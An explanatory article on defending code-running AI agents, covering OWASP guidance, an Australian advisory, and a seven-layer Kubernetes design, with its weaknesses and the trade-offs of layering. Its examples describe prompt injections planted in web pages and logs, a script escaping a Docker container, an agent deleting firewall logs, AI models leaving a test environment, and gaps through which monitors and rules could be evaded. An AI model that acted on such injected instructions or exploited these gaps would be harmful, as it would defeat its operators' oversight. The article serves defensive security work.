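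OWASP, too, asks for both isolation and checks on the code. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced OWASP's list of the main risks for agents, which puts unexpected code execution fifth. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) illustrates this risk with Auto-GPT, an early agent that visited a web page containing an instruction to download and run a script. Auto-GPT ran the script in a Docker container, and the script escaped to the host through mistakes in the container's configuration.

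Velida's *Preventing Unexpected Code Execution in AI Agents* quotes OWASP's guidelines for this risk, which include sandboxed containers with strict limits, taint tracking on generated code, and checks between writing code and running it. OWASP also recommends human approval for runs with elevated permissions and a ban on `eval` in live agents.

Velida's own application, a chatbot for personal health data, avoids most of the problem by giving its agent less power. The agent has 12 tools that can only read records, and it cannot run generated code. The tools still check the model's inputs, for example by rejecting invalid dates. This approach works when developers know in advance what people will ask. A sales assistant built this way could report last quarter's totals, but it couldn't write a new analysis for an unexpected question.

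Government agencies are stricter about which tasks agents should do. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends overlapping controls at every point where information enters or leaves the system. It also says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access. Taken literally, this advice would rule out much of what companies now do with coding agents.

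The guidance relies heavily on agents checking other agents. It recommends that a second agent check new tasks against policy, that several agents agree on actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve actions with high stakes. Agreement among agents is weak evidence if they run on the same model.

Removing permissions is often simpler. In one example in the guidance, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because it has permission to. The guidance also recommends isolating agents in environments where they can't write to logs, which would prevent the deletion even if no other agent recognised the request as suspicious.

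### A seven-layer design for Kubernetes

Podala Narasimha's framework, published in October 2026, shows how these layers could fit together. It is for agents that help run services on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many servers. Such an agent might investigate an alert, write a script to diagnose the fault and restart the affected service.

The framework assumes that a successful prompt injection gives the attacker control of everything the agent does afterwards. It also draws on Willison's observation, which Meta turned into a rule for designing agents. Serious harm usually requires an agent to have three things in one session: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to communicate externally or change something. Removing any one of them greatly limits what an attacker can do.

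| Layer | Main controls |
|---|---|
| 1. Identity | Each agent has its own account, and sandboxes have no access token |
| 2. Authorisation | The cluster's control server rejects forbidden changes, such as deleting a service |
| 3. Isolation | Generated scripts run in a new gVisor or virtual-machine sandbox for each session |
| 4. Network | Agents can reach only a few approved destinations, and sandboxes usually none outside |
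| 5. Tool gateway | A gateway checks every action, including its details, before passing it on |
| 6. Data and secrets | Secrets stay out of the agent's reach, and one agent reads logs while another plans changes |
| 7. Detection | Monitors look for unusual behaviour, and an administrator can cut the agent off |

Approvals and budgets apply across all seven layers. In production, an agent can read data and propose changes by itself, but it needs approval to change a running service and can't delete one at all.

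Suppose an alert reports errors in an online shop's checkout service:

1. A reading agent summarises the recent logs for a planning agent.
2. The planning agent proposes restarting the service.
3. The gateway holds the request and shows an engineer exactly what would change.
4. If the engineer approves, the gateway sends the request to a tool server, which has the credentials to make the change.
5. The control server checks the request again before restarting the service.

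The engineer's approval covers only that request and expires, so the agent can't reuse it for something else.

Suppose an attacker has planted an instruction in the logs for any agent that reads it to free up capacity by shutting down the checkout service. The planning agent receives the text only as quoted data. If it follows the instruction anyway and requests zero copies of the service, the gateway rejects the request because its policy forbids that number. If the gateway is misconfigured, the control server should reject the request instead. The rejections also alert the administrators.

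If the attacker gets the agent to write a malicious script, the script's sandbox contains no access token and has no route to the internet. To take over the host, the script would have to escape gVisor or a virtual machine.

The framework also covers failures that don't involve an attacker. For example, an agent might keep restarting the checkout service when the real fault is in a database, and make the problem worse. A budget limits the number of changes to each service, and a circuit breaker stops the agent after repeated failures and calls a person. Podala Narasimha considers such runaway loops the most likely harm in practice.

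### Where the Kubernetes design could fail

Nobody has reported a test of the whole design. Podala Narasimha assessed it by working through four attacks on paper and judging which layers would help against ten kinds of threat. The paper reports no attack success rates, no measurements of cost or delay, and no exercise in which people tried to break in.

The printed examples show why testing matters. Podala Narasimha counts three independent obstacles to the attack through the logs, the last being the control server's rule. But the example of that rule covers only accounts in the agents' own namespace, a named section of the cluster. In the full architecture, agents can't reach the control server, and the tool servers make the changes using accounts in a different namespace, which the example doesn't cover. Podala Narasimha writes that the rules should cover those accounts too, but a team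 that copied the example without extending it would be missing the third obstacle.

The example network rule also lets agents look up any domain name. A hijacked agent could therefore leak log data through name lookups.

Two of the layers may also interfere with each other. The seventh layer includes a monitor that watches the host's kernel and should kill any script that opens an access token. But the scripts run behind a separate kernel, which could hide them from the monitor, much as Cowork's virtual machine hides its activity from a company's security software.

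The gateway could be a shared cause of failure. By Podala Narasimha's own assessment, it helps against nine of the ten threats and is a main defence against six of them. It also holds requests waiting for approval and logs every action. An attacker who took it over could therefore weaken several defences at once. The control server's rules repeat some of the gateway's checks for this reason, so a mistake in those rules would be particularly serious.

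None of the seven layers scans the scripts that the agent writes. That omission seems reasonable for a diagnostic script that runs once in a disposable sandbox. But the agent can also propose lasting changes through pull requests, and Podala Narasimha relies on human reviewers to catch subtly harmful ones. Scanning those changes would take little extra work.

Podala Narasimha proposes experiments that would answer many of these questions. One would run the same tasks and attacks with no controls, with each layer alone and with all of them together. Another would switch off the upper layers and check whether the lower ones still prevent harm. This test would probably reveal the gap in the control server's rule, because the attack would succeed once the gateway was off.

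How much of the design a team would have to build itself also depends on its cloud provider. Google's Kubernetes service offers a managed sandbox for agents, and Microsoft's can run containers in small virtual machines. Amazon's had no managed equivalent when Podala Narasimha wrote the paper, so its customers would have to install and update the isolation software themselves.

### Objections to using many layers

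One objection is that a long list of safeguards can make people feel protected when they are not. Until recently, GitLab's agents always ran without a sandbox if the system couldn't create one. The job log contained a warning, but the task could finish normally, so a user who didn't read the log might never find out. Version 19.6 added an option to stop such jobs. The option isn't a complete guarantee for projects with custom software images, because GitLab checks for a sandbox program that the project may supply.

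The best response is to test each layer separately. GitLab suggests running a task that prints evidence of what the sandbox blocked. A team could run a script that tries to write outside its workspace and contact a forbidden domain, then repeat the test after every update. Good documentation would also help, but Willison complains that makers of sandboxing products rarely document them thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how much to trust them.

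Another objection is that each new layer adds software that can fail, as Anthropic's custom proxy and Docker's credential broker did. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that every component gives attackers another target and that complex systems can fail because of small incompatibilities between their parts.

Some layers add more danger than others. A filter that can only refuse commands adds little, provided people don't relax their other defences because of it. A broker that holds everyone's keys adds much more, because a bug can send those keys to an attacker. Teams should use established components where they can, and spend most of their testing time on the custom parts that hold secrets or can grant exceptions.

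Strict controls can also backfire when users turn them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. Gusto, one of its customers, adopted auto mode because frequent prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

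A weaker control that people leave on can be safer than a stronger one that they turn off. Suppose a strict sandbox fails to stop 1% of attacks but 25% of users disable it, while a looser one fails to stop 3% and only 5% of users disable it. If every attack succeeds without a sandbox, about 26% of attacks succeed with the strict sandbox and about 8% with the looser one.

Some controls should still be strict. NVIDIA recommends a company-wide ban, which no user can override, on access to the most sensitive files. It also recommends letting agents work freely on most project files, allowing exceptions for specific needs, and requiring the user's approval for everything else. Anthropic's 84% drop in permission prompts suggests that sandboxes can also reduce interruptions. Administrators should be able to enforce the few rules that matter most without making ordinary work difficult.

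Finally, one strong boundary might be a better use of the money. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, which has a commercial interest in the subject, argues that many sandboxes are badly built. He thinks the July incident in which OpenAI's models left their test environment would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox.

He recommends a public scoring system that rates how firmly a sandbox enforces each of its protections. A control that a program can ignore scores 1 out of 4, while a kernel restriction that can't be undone scores 3. The system scores seven kinds of protection, including file access, network access, credentials and audit records, so even a "single strong boundary" is a set of layers, any of which somebody could leave out or configure badly.

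Going by the earlier invented numbers, the better choice seems to depend on how many times an attacker can try. Suppose a team has only the boundary, with a hole on 2% of machines, and must choose between halving that figure and adding the filter that misses 20% of attacks. For a single attack, the filter is better, since it reduces the risk to 0.4% and the stronger boundary reduces it only to 1%. If the attacker tries 100 times, the stronger boundary still reduces the risk to 1%, but the filter leaves it at about 2%.

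A team that runs code influenced by strangers should therefore usually pay for the boundary first. It also needs to budget for checking what the agent produces, since no boundary does that.
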